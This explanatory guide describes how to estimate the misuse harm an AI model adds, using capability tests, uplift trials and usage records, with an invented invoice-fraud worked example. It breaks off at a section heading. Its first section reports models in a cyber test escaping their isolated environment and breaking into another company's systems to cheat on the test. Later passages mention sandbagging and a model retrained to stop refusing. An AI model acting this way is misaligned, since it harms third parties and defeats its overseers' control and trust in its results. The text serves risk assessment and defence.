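# Estimating how much an AI model adds to misuse, from capability tests and usage records

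## What the assessment estimates, and how to set out the path to harm

An AI misuse assessment estimates how much more harm people deliberately cause because a particular AI model is available to them. The harms range from invoice fraud and network break-ins to biological weapons and covert propaganda. Companies that develop large AI models make these assessments when deciding whether to release a model and how closely to guard it. Government institutes and independent researchers make them too. The evidence comes mostly from tests of what the model can do and records of what its users have tried to do with it. Tests don't show who will attempt misuse, and records include only the attempts that the developer's monitoring caught. Estimating harm requires both kinds of evidence, along with several other facts.

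Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model by a person or group to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes it from misalignment, in which the AI system itself knowingly acts against its developer's intent. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models in an internal cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, for information that helped them cheat on the test. On this account, no person set out to harm Hugging Face, so a misuse assessment would not cover the incident, though it would cover a criminal's use of the same capabilities.

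A threat actor is a person or group that tries to cause harm, and assessors describe one by skill, resources and aim. The path to harm is the steps from that actor's intention to actual harm, and the bottleneck is the step that most limits how many attempts succeed. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, or can help a person do, under set conditions. Uplift is the difference between what a threat actor achieves with the model and without it. An uplift trial measures this difference by giving some people the model and comparing them with people who do the same task without it.

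Usage data are records of real use: conversations, automatic flags, account bans and investigations. Safeguards are measures that stop or detect misuse, such as refusals, blocking filters, monitoring and bans. The detection rate is the share of real misuse that the developer's monitoring catches. For an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the detection rate is close to zero because the developer cannot see what people do with their copies.

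### Added harm as a sum over paths

One identity holds the rest of the work together:

added harm = sum over paths of (attempts using the model) × (chance of success with the model − chance of success without it) × (damage per success)

Each factor refers to one path over a fixed period, usually a year, and the damage needs a common unit such as dollars or deaths. Because the factors multiply, a path adds nothing to the total if nobody tries it, even when the test result is alarming. The same is true if people make thousands of attempts but would have done equally well without the model.

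*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, is the closest published basis for the identity. It multiplies four quantities: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The product is estimated once for a baseline with little or no use of AI and again for actors who have AI. The identity above merges actors and attempts into one count and holds damage fixed. This makes it easier to use, but it needs care in two places.

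Some people would never have tried without the model. Their chance of success without it is zero, so all the harm they cause counts as added harm. The model may also increase the damage per success, for instance by helping a thief pick richer victims. The identity then leaves out the extra damage from crimes that would have happened anyway, which equals attempts × chance of success without the model × the rise in damage per success. An assessor who expects such a rise should add that term.

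An assessment should estimate the chance of success with the model as people can actually get it, including its safeguards. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the SaferAI method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It assumes that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous capabilities, either by getting round the safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model. That assumption will tend to overstate the risk from a well-guarded model.

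The evidence falls unevenly across the factors:

| Factor | What capability tests supply | What usage data supply | What neither supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts using the model | Nothing | A count of caught attempts, which the assessor must correct for the detection rate | Attempts on downloaded copies of open-weight models |
| Chance of success with the model | Performance on the steps that testers can safely imitate | An occasional sign of how an attempt ended | Success against real defenders |
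| Chance of success without it | The comparison group's results in an uplift trial | Almost nothing | What this actor would have used instead |
| Damage per success | Nothing | Now and then, a victim whom investigators can trace | Typical losses, which have to come from police, insurers and victims |

The outside sources also have gaps. As Murray and colleagues point out in the cyber report, attackers publish very little and mostly about their successes, while victims can report only the attacks they detect and often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Figures for the number of actors and for attempts per actor are especially sparse. No single factor drove the increase in risk across all nine models, which is a reason to keep even the factors with the worst data. But this result gives little indication of how large any factor is, because the numbers behind it came largely from a language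 model playing the part of security experts, and the report calls its results illustrative.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts evidence by the uncertainty it reduces. Given an AI system X and a malicious use Y, an assessor asks whether X can do Y at all (the plausibility stage), how well X does Y (the performance stage), and whether people use X to do Y in practice (the observed-use stage). Someone has to think of Y first, because nobody will test whether a system that imitates voices could break into air traffic radio if the possibility hasn't occurred to them. To identify malicious uses, Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking experts, studying past misuse of similar technology, working through published lists of risks, noting what worries policymakers, and analysing high-risk systems for weak points.

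Plausibility work consists mostly of red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to elicit the harmful behaviour, sometimes with the help of other AI models. Testers can do it before release and fairly quickly. Success at a task similar to the harmful one may be enough. For example, a system that designs harmless new chemicals might plausibly design harmful ones. The main weakness is that failing to elicit the behaviour proves little, because a better prompt, an added tool or a second try might have produced it. Goldstein and Sastry see no clear point at which testers have tried hard enough.

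At the performance stage, a single success no longer matters much. Whether a threat actor would use the system depends on its quality, reliability, cost and ease of use, and on its advantage over the tools already available. Assessors study these with fixed question sets, experiments with people, and cost models. In one field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by an AI model, and the legislators answered the AI letters only a few percent less often. By contrast, in an exercise at MIT, students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise attracted policymakers' attention, but it included no comparison with an ordinary search engine, so it was evidence only of plausibility. Results from even good experiments apply imperfectly to the real world, and the most informative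 experiments would require the cooperation of criminals or hostile states.

For observed use, the assessor looks at what people do with the system, who they are and how often they do it. Developers can monitor their own services, journalists and outside investigators can look for signs of misuse elsewhere, including misuse of open-weight models, and researchers can compile databases of incidents. Observing use corrects bad guesses about intentions. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing the source code of encryption software would let the Soviets into American networks, but the threat that appeared was criminals using encryption to hide. The evidence is direct but partial, since the misuse that escapes notice may differ from the misuse that investigators find. It also dates quickly, because people who ignored one generation of models may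 take up the next.

Plausibility determines which paths enter the identity's sum, performance helps estimate the difference between the two chances of success, and observed use helps estimate the number of attempts. No stage covers the damage per success. CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Goldstein works, says in its summary of the paper that risk depends on both likelihood and severity, and that the framework covers likelihood and leaves severity to other research. This division is reasonable because the damage from a successful attack depends far more on the victims and their defences than on anything a test of the model could measure, though observed cases do give some idea of how grave the misuse is. But an assessor who considers only likelihood could rank many clumsy scams above a very unlikely pathogen attack. Goldstein and Sastry also write mainly about people using a system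 and say little about systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, a gap that matters more in 2026 than it did when they wrote.

### Writing down the path

The assessor's first task is to write down each path to harm before looking at any evidence. Someone who starts from the test results can easily define the path to fit whatever was tested. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and Avyay M., 2025) criticizes current methods for relying on selective testing and undocumented assumptions, and for often making no serious attempt to assess the set of pathways by which an AI system could do harm.

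A description of the path to harm begins with the actor. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected the descriptions of threat actors in twelve AI developers' safety policies and found them hard to use. Magic came closest to a profile, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Other developers wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor at all. Without clear descriptions, two developers may believe they have measured the same risk when one pictured a lone amateur and the other a funded team. Zhang proposes describing actors by six attributes, each with four or five tiers, and compares filling these in beforehand to medical researchers committing to an analysis plan before a trial. The last column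 of the table applies the scheme to an invented group of invoice fraudsters.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Invoice-fraud group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types prompts into existing services | Makes breakthroughs in what AI can do | Lowest tier |
| Prior knowledge of the field | None | Intuitive mastery | Has run this fraud before, unaided |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more | Six people, informal leader |
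| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, purpose-built facilities | Public resources, plus bank accounts in borrowed names |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | $1,000 to $50,000 |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | One week to one month |

Profiles like these change what a tester should do. Zhang contrasts a radicalised graduate microbiologist working alone with a criminal hacking group of five. The microbiologist already has most of the knowledge, so the useful test is whether the model helps an expert to plan. For the hackers, who have money and tools but know little about their targets, it is more useful to test whether the model supplies that knowledge.

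The scheme is a master's project. It covers only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so using it for fraud extends its scope. Its tiers are also easy to misapply. Zhang's own profile puts the microbiologist in the second tier for technical sophistication, which is for people who run their own copy of a model, but the accompanying description is of someone with little experience beyond consumer chat services. The six attributes are all capacities, so the assessor has to add the actor's aim, which has a considerable effect on how many attempts there will be.

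Next come the steps. Murray and colleagues offer a practical rule in their cyber models: include a step only if failing at it would end the attempt, and do not split up steps that nearly always succeed. The chance of success for the whole path is then

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of completing that step given that the earlier ones succeeded. If two independent routes, with chances a and b, would each complete a step and the actor can try both, the chance for that step is a + b − ab.

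The bottleneck is normally the step with the lowest chance of success, because it has the most room to improve. Improving a step that succeeds half the time can at most double the output of the whole path, but improving one that succeeds a tenth of the time could multiply it by ten. Rodriguez and colleagues, whose work on cyberattacks Murray and colleagues summarise in the methodology paper, instead count as a bottleneck any step that takes at least 10% of the attacker's total resources, and then measure how far AI reduces the resources it takes. Murray and colleagues prefer to use likelihood, which they consider more likely to carry over from one kind of harm to another. Recording the resources each step takes is still useful, because AI may reduce them enough to allow many more attempts, even if the chance of success stays the same.

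For each step, the assessor also records what the actor could use if this model did not exist, such as specialist software, hired help or another AI model. These alternatives determine the chance of success without the model. They therefore also determine whether the estimate describes marginal risk (what one model adds beyond other available models and tools) or something broader, such as the industry-wide "absolute risk" in Anthropic's risk reports.

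The last entry is what trace, if any, the step would leave in the developer's records. Some steps involve the model directly and leave a conversation, while others happen in a laboratory or at a bank and leave nothing. Writing this down early helps prevent the common error of treating an empty log as reassuring about a step that could never have appeared in it.

CSIS gives a list of six things to measure that works well as a check on the finished description:

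- the harmful outcome, and the threshold at which it counts as having happened
- the actor, and the resources that actor already has
- the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens
- the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
- the human work and physical constraints that remain
- whether the same capability also helps defenders

The primer pictures the actor's resources as a ladder and the harmful outcome as a gate, with the model adding some of the missing rungs. This picture suits outcomes that are out of reach for nearly everyone, such as building a nuclear weapon. It suits fraud less well, because thousands of people already commit fraud and a model changes how often they succeed. The list also leaves out how many actors would try, so the assessor has to add that.

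### An invoice fraud, step by step

Suppose the group in the table above wants firms to pay genuine suppliers' invoices into accounts the group controls. Each firm it targets counts as one attempt. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Chance without the model | Chance with it | Existing alternative | Trace in the developer's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a firm that owes a supplier money, and the clerk who pays | 0.5 | 0.8 | Web searches, stolen data | Questions about firms and staff, much like sales research |
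| Send the clerk a message that passes as the supplier's | 0.1 | 0.2 | Templates, a fluent accomplice, another AI model | Letters announcing new bank details, for many different suppliers |
| Have the clerk change the details without phoning the supplier | 0.2 | 0.2 | Pressure by telephone | Perhaps the clerk's replies, pasted in for an answer |
| Move the money before the bank recalls it | 0.5 | 0.5 | Accomplices with bank accounts | None |

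The model helps with the research and the writing. The cyber report by Murray and colleagues gives some support for choosing these steps. Of its nine scenarios, phishing and invoice fraud by amateurs showed the largest proportional rise in risk with the AI systems of late 2025. The simulated experts attributed the rise to personalised emails and easier collection of information about targets. But the report had no benchmark for deceiving people and extrapolated from hacking exercises, so it is better evidence of which steps might change than of how much they would change.

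Multiplying down the columns gives a chance of success of 0.005 without the model and 0.016 with it. Over 2,000 attempts a year, the expected number of thefts rises from 10 to 32. At $50,000 a theft, the added harm is 2,000 × 0.011 × $50,000, or $1.1 million a year.

Without the model, writing a convincing message is the step most likely to fail. With the model, that step succeeds as often as the next one, in which the clerk fails to phone the supplier. Whether the clerk phones depends on the firm's habits. If firms checked changes of bank details so reliably that only 2% of convincing messages got through, the added harm would fall to $110,000 with no change in the model. A test of the model's writing would not detect this reduction.

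The numbers come from different sources. The developer's records could support the figure of 2,000 attempts, after a correction for attempts that monitoring missed. For the message step, Goldstein and Sastry suggest a harmless experiment in which a company that already plans to send its staff fake phishing emails as training includes some that an AI model wrote. The bank's recall rate and the average loss have to come from banks and police.

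The estimate also depends on what would have happened without the model. If half of the 2,000 attempts would not have happened without it, the added harm rises to $1.35 million. If instead the group could have used a freely available rival model that raises the first two chances to 0.7 and 0.18, about 25 thefts would have happened anyway, and the added harm falls to $340,000.

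## Reading capability tests

In a table like the one for the invoice fraud, capability tests can fill in only the chances of success at steps where the model does some of the work. The three main ways to estimate those chances are to give the model tasks that a computer can mark, to ask experts to try to get harmful help from it, and to give people access to it and measure how well they do.

### Automated tasks, red-teaming and human trials

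Automated tests are the easiest to repeat. The usual one in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters, which a program can check. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, a guide from the AI security testing company Irregular, explains how to turn many results into one level. Testers group the tasks by difficulty, run each several times and plot the success rate against difficulty. The model's level is the difficulty at which the success rate falls to a chosen value, such as 10%.

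Whether a 10% success rate is worrying depends on the attack. If an attacker can retry freely and the tries are independent, 22 tries give a 90% chance of at least one success. But the attacker may get only one try if a failure alerts the defender. Irregular therefore treats the level as one input to an assessment, and the level indicates risk only once someone has worked out what abilities a particular attack requires.

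An automated score measures what a model can do alone, with whatever tools the testers gave it. A model might fail the whole task but still help a person with the hardest part, or pass without adding anything to what an expert can already do. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a good reason to run automated tests anyway. A skilled attacker might achieve more by building an agent, a program that lets the model act through software tools, than by chatting with the model.

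A low score on a set of written questions can mean that the model doesn't know the answers or that it refuses to give them. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, separately scores a model's knowledge, its refusals and the harmfulness of its answers. The knowledge score alone overstates the risk, since the model may refuse to share what it knows, but a high refusal rate can understate the risk if the few answers the model does give are the useful ones.

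Expert red-teaming shows that a determined tester could get a certain kind of help from a model. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that these exercises usually end as soon as harmful content appears, without checking whether a user could act on it or would have found it with a search engine. Experts may also grade a model's answers. Google, for example, had specialists judge its Gemini models' replies to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such grades measure the quality of the text, and experts disagree about how much risk that text adds.

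Only a trial with human participants measures uplift directly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) separates the ways in which one can mislead:

- The outcome may be a poor stand-in for the skill. AI can raise a score by making answers longer and more fluent.
- Something other than the model may explain the difference, or hide it, for example if the comparison group uses AI on its own.
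- The result may not carry over to other people, longer tasks or newer models.
- The sample may be too small.

It is hard to keep the comparison group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that participants can use commercial AI tools after hours and that search engines now include AI output. Both would make the measured uplift too low. With weak incentives, a paid volunteer may also give up where a committed attacker would continue. Small samples are the most common problem. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 30% with it, and each group has ten people, the unaided group would do as well or better in about one trial in five. Published results for weapons-related tasks range from no significant effect to a fourfold gain in novices' accuracy, according to the comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN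 Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes, after a trial of its protocol with volunteers, that uplift studies should aim for a rich description of how people work with the model rather than for statistical power. This approach is useful for finding the bottleneck, since watching a few people struggle may reveal which step stops them. However, it cannot supply the difference in success rates needed to estimate added harm.

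### The upper-bound argument

Developers have relied heavily on one inference from these tests, which the safety literature calls an inability argument. If a model still cannot do a task after testers remove its safeguards, prompt it as well as they can and give it good tools, then users cannot get that help from it. *Safety Cases* (2024) set out the argument's general premises, and Goemans and colleagues worked it through for cyberattacks, roughly as follows.

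1. Choose the paths to harm. They recommend starting with the easiest, on the reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere.
2. For each path, choose a proxy task, a safe exercise on which success should go together with success at the harmful task.
3. Set a threshold from the performance of real people. In their example, the model must not raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".
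4. Get the best performance out of the model that the path calls for. This work is called elicitation, and it includes prompting, added tools, repeated attempts and further training, known as fine-tuning.
5. If the results stay below the threshold, conclude that the model does not make this path appreciably easier.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested how capable an adversary could make gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI was preparing to release. They assumed the adversary had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the model until it almost never refused, then trained it further on biology questions with a web browser and on hacking exercises. Overall, it still did worse than o3, an existing model that OpenAI had rated below "High", its label for a capability that significantly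 increases existing routes to severe harm. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the further-trained model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

In that study, the release version of the model scored zero on a set of free-response biology questions because it refused to answer, while a version retrained to remove refusals scored above the human experts. A tester who used only the release version would have wrongly concluded that the model was incapable of answering the questions.

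The argument holds only if testers elicit at least as much capability from the model as users eventually will. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined one part of elicitation, how much computing the model may use while it works. This is measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads or writes. They ran up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, and on the sets outside cybersecurity they used token budgets ten to a thousand times the usual ones. The models could also summarise earlier work when they ran short of room for text, and submit answers repeatedly. Scores rose substantially in cybersecurity, mathematics and software, and newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. Testing with a budget that was adequate for last year's model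 may therefore understate what this year's model can do by a wider margin.

The token budget can have a large effect on test results. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of the narrow cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of skilled human work to about 14. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones an assessor cares about most. If the score is still rising when testing stops, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do and cannot support the upper-bound argument.

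More computing does not always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, but a much larger token budget brought negligible improvement. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, as it can when testing code. In AISI's cyber tests, the model learned whether each answer was right. An attacker may get similar feedback from the target system, but someone working in a laboratory might wait weeks for it.

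The amount of elicitation needed depends on the actor. Goemans and colleagues accept limited effort for amateurs but require the best known methods for well-equipped groups, and they warn that a state may have private training data that no tester can match. Developers' policies tend to be vague about how much elicitation they require. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% on this criterion for tying its elicitation to threat actors' resources, but faulted it for not saying what those resources were. Profiles that state an actor's money and time, like Zhang's, would provide that information. Testers should also check for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of it, but testers need to reassess this with each new model.

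Better tools after release can also defeat the argument. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that attackers with small computing budgets could improve a hacking agent considerably, so a score from the day of release understates the later threat. Falling prices have a similar effect, because poorer groups can then afford large token budgets. One remedy in the template by Goemans and colleagues is to set the threshold well below the level of real concern. Another is to watch what outside developers achieve with similar models and repeat the test when their results improve. The threshold needs a wider margin for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall it.

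A badly chosen proxy task is a less obvious problem. The upper-bound argument works only if the proxy is no harder than the help the user wants. Suppose a tester asks a model to run the whole invoice fraud against a simulated firm, and it fails because it handles telephone calls badly. The six fraudsters can make their own calls and want only a convincing letter, and the failure doesn't show that the model can't write one. Goemans and colleagues add that a developer eager to release a model has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly, so someone outside the company should check the choice.

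If a model passes a test almost every time, the test is saturated and cannot support an inability argument, which claims that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm. AISI reported in 2026 that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, which would take a skilled person up to 12 hours. They did so even with a small budget, so the institute could no longer tell how long a task had to be before the models became unreliable. Testers can build harder tasks, but if the model passes those too, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards prevent misuse. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that inability arguments would be a starting point and would lose their central place in the long run.

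*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) described the tests of the time as generally insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. A failed test is still persuasive evidence that a model lacks the capability when the model fails an easy proxy task by a wide margin after a serious attempt at elicitation. The evidence is weak when the model falls just short, and weaker still if nobody tried fine-tuning or a larger budget.

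### Why a high score does not establish harm

Wallace and colleagues treat poor results in their hacking exercises as a strong sign that a model lacks necessary skills, but they do not treat good results as proof of High capability. The exercises were simpler than a real company's network and left out much of what an attacker has to do.

Other bottlenecks can keep the harm small. In the invoice fraud, a model that did the research and wrote the letters perfectly could raise the success rate to at most 10%, because clerks still phone the supplier and banks still recall payments.

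There may also be few people who want to use the capability. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) cites research on adversarial examples, which are images altered so subtly that only a machine misreads them. The 2013 paper that drew attention to them has more than 18,000 citations. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found a striking absence of documented cases in which criminals used the mathematical technique to cause harm, and people who want to fool a camera tend to use simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

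An upper-bound test also leaves out the safeguards, so the assessor has to allow for them separately, unless the model is open-weight.

Reliability matters more in long projects. If any mistake ended the attempt, a model that completes each stage 90% of the time would finish ten stages in a row about 35% of the time, and twenty about 12% of the time. A person or agent able to catch and correct mistakes will do better, but scores on short exercises don't measure how often errors go unnoticed over several weeks. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* notes that AISI's cyber tests cover only some of the abilities a real attack would need.

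### From benchmark score to risk: the 2025 cyber paper

In a February 2025 paper, Lukošiūtė and Swanda, then at Cisco, argued against treating a solved hacking exercise as direct evidence of risk. Their framework borrows three parts from ordinary risk assessment. The assessor first identifies the hazard, a concrete way to misuse the model. For frequency analysis, the assessor combines the model's reliability with the reasons attackers might adopt it: lower costs, the chance to attack many more victims at once, little need for skill, and better odds of getting past defences. For impact analysis, the assessor considers who would use the capability, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who could not have attacked before.

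Lukošiūtė and Swanda illustrate this with phishing emails. The FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, although a model that writes such emails cheaply and fluently seems bound to attract criminals. Another count of phishing fell suddenly after Freenom, a service that gave away web domains, closed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the difficulty of writing emails was probably not what limited phishing, though they allow that criminals may just be slow to adopt the models. Fluency may even be the wrong thing to test. The security researcher Cormac Herley has argued that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply.

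For their own test, they chose attackers asking a chatbot for help with small technical jobs, the use that developers had documented best. They wrote 100 requests based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Each had a version that stated the malicious purpose and a neutral version with more technical detail, such as a question about why a script wasn't saving a file. A program marked the answers by looking for expected phrases or running the code. For comparison, they measured how often the models complied with requests from two existing test sets, HarmBench and CyberSecEval 2.

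| Model | Complied, HarmBench | Complied, CyberSecEval 2 | Complied, purpose stated | Complied, neutral wording | Correct, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 50% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 45% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 60% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

The models complied with at least 90% of the neutral requests and answered about half correctly, though Gemini answered far fewer correctly. The low figures for HarmBench suggest that tests with openly malicious questions overstate how much protection refusals provide. Stricter refusals would not be an easy fix, because system administrators ask many of the same things.

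Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that their results warranted only moderate concern. AI help made attackers somewhat faster and sped up their learning, but it did not cut their costs much or let them attack on a far larger scale. Complete beginners could not carry out an attack with it. It would appeal to many kinds of attackers, including state groups, but it sped up known techniques and was useful mainly to people who already had technical knowledge.

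This conclusion is more a reasoned opinion than a measurement. The framework has no rule for weighing its factors, so another assessor could reach a different answer. The paper recommends comparing a model with existing tools and unaided people, but its own benchmark made neither comparison. The benchmark also included no requests about gaining initial access to a network or moving within one, and its phrase matching can mark a correct answer wrong. The paper also discusses the objection that broad testing is useful as an early warning because nobody can predict which capabilities attackers will adopt. Its answer is that frameworks do miss things, but researchers with limited time have to set priorities.

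Models have improved a great deal since then. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that leading models frequently complete apprentice-level work and occasionally complete tasks that require ten years' experience. A later version of Mythos Preview completed both of the institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish. The 50% accuracy figure therefore applies only to models from 2024 or earlier. The judgement about scale also needs revisiting, because it concerned a person asking questions one at a time, and an agent can do much more of the work. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had said that cheap automation and easily available agents would raise their estimate.

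Researchers have begun to measure cost, following an earlier recommendation. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) plots security agents' results against spending. On Cybench, success rose with the budget. In a defensive exercise, the best model used roughly a tenth as many tokens as some other models. Such figures help an assessor judge whether a fraudster or a small criminal group would bother to use the model.

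### Measuring the person and the model together

The proposal by Vaccaro and colleagues is a position paper from MIT about how to run human trials. It asks for at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The middle condition shows whether the person contributes anything or merely passes on the model's output. The main measure is

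U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it)

A U of 1 means no uplift. If people without the model score zero, U is infinite, which the paper would treat as a warning that the model has made a new group of people dangerous. The paper also calls for larger samples, to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. Researchers who find no significant difference would then have to test whether the effect is small enough to ignore.

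The paper's evidence is a table of nine entries from earlier studies, most of them on biological or chemical weapons, and it reports no new experiment. Five entries give a value for U, ranging from 0.94 to 2.5, and only two include a result marked as statistically significant. Four do not state the sample size, and only one has public data. The table is a good reason to run better trials, but it can't show that the proposed method works.

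The ratio alone doesn't show how much harm a model adds. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give U = 5, but the second adds a hundred times as many successes per attempt. The identity for added harm uses the difference between the two rates, so trials should report both. U can also be infinite by chance. If 10% of people could do the task unaided, a comparison group of eight would have no successes 43% of the time. Many of the published ratios compare scores for written plans, and doubling a score need not double anyone's chance of carrying out the plan. The paper gives U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect worth detecting, but that is above every value in its own table, and even a doubling would be serious for a common crime.

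Vaccaro and colleagues also propose a more rigorous way to choose proxy tasks. They would describe every task by 18 characteristics, such as the expertise and materials it needs, and calculate how similar the proxy is to the harmful task. Researchers would then check whether uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. The idea is useful but unfinished. In their appendix, they accept a correlation of 0.25 between the two uplifts, which would explain only about 6% of the variation. With the illustrative values in their worked example, a proxy with no similarity to the harmful task would still have a 68% chance of counting as valid. And since nobody can ethically measure uplift on the most dangerous tasks, researchers would have to validate the proxies on milder ones.

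### Signs of over-reading and under-reading

Readers of an assessment over-read a test when they infer more danger than it supports. Some signs are visible in the text:

- A success rate turns into a statement about risk, with no named actor and no comparison with people who lack the model.
- The assessment reports the best of many attempts without explaining how an attacker would recognise the good one.
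- Testers gave hints or corrections that a real user would not have had.
- The scores come from a model without safeguards, but the conclusion is about the public service.

Under-reading a capability test means ruling out danger that the result leaves possible. An assessment may count a refusal as an inability, or report "no significant difference" in a trial of twenty people as "no uplift". It may omit the token budget or give results for only one. It may also make a broad claim that AI can't do something based on tests of an old or cheap model.

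That last fault is common in academic work. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It estimated that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Of the full papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21% disclosed whether it was on. The median paper tested models 10.45 points behind the best publicly available one on an index of general capability, more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers did not state when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor often had to estimate the date. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the gap was 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests on newer models, so they don't know how many of the negative findings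 would still hold.

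## Counting misuse in usage records

Usage data are the main evidence on the number of attempts, the first factor in the identity. But a case must pass through several stages to appear in a published figure, and some cases drop out at each one.

### From an attempt to a published case

Suppose the invoice fraudsters ask a hosted model, which runs on its developer's computers, for a letter that passes as a supplier's. A developer has a record of the request only if the fraudsters chose its model. For the attempt to be counted, a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into suspicious and innocent, must then flag the letter. Genuine suppliers also write to customers about new bank details, so a classifier that checks one letter at a time may not flag it. At this step, the count is most likely to miss attempts that look like ordinary work.

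An investigator may then read the flagged conversation and look for connected accounts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Anthropic's system for analysing conversations, notes that users send millions of messages a day, far more than people could review. Investigators have to choose which conversations to read, and they are unlikely to start with a single odd letter. If they uncover the fraud, the developer may warn the users, suspend them or ban them. A group with twenty accounts may lose all twenty, or only the three that the investigator connected, and a group that goes undetected loses none, so the number of bans can be well above or below the number of groups.

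Only a few cases become public in any detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical. The share of espionage in such a collection therefore cannot be used to estimate its share of all misuse, and routine invoice fraud might not appear at all. The study of 832 banned accounts, discussed under cyberattacks below, covers many more cases, but it too includes only people whom monitoring caught.

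Cases also differ greatly in size. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. An assessor could count this as one campaign, one break-in or about 200 thefts. The assessor has to choose a unit that matches the path to harm before putting the count into the identity. In the invoice example, an attempt means one targeted firm, so a conversation that produces letters to forty firms counts as forty attempts, while ten conversations about the same clerk count as one.

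Case studies are more useful as evidence of what happens within an attempt, which a count of flags doesn't show. Anthropic's investigators could often see which steps the model carried out and sometimes what the attackers got. For example, they found that a suspected Russian espionage group had taken more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

### Why bans are not a rate

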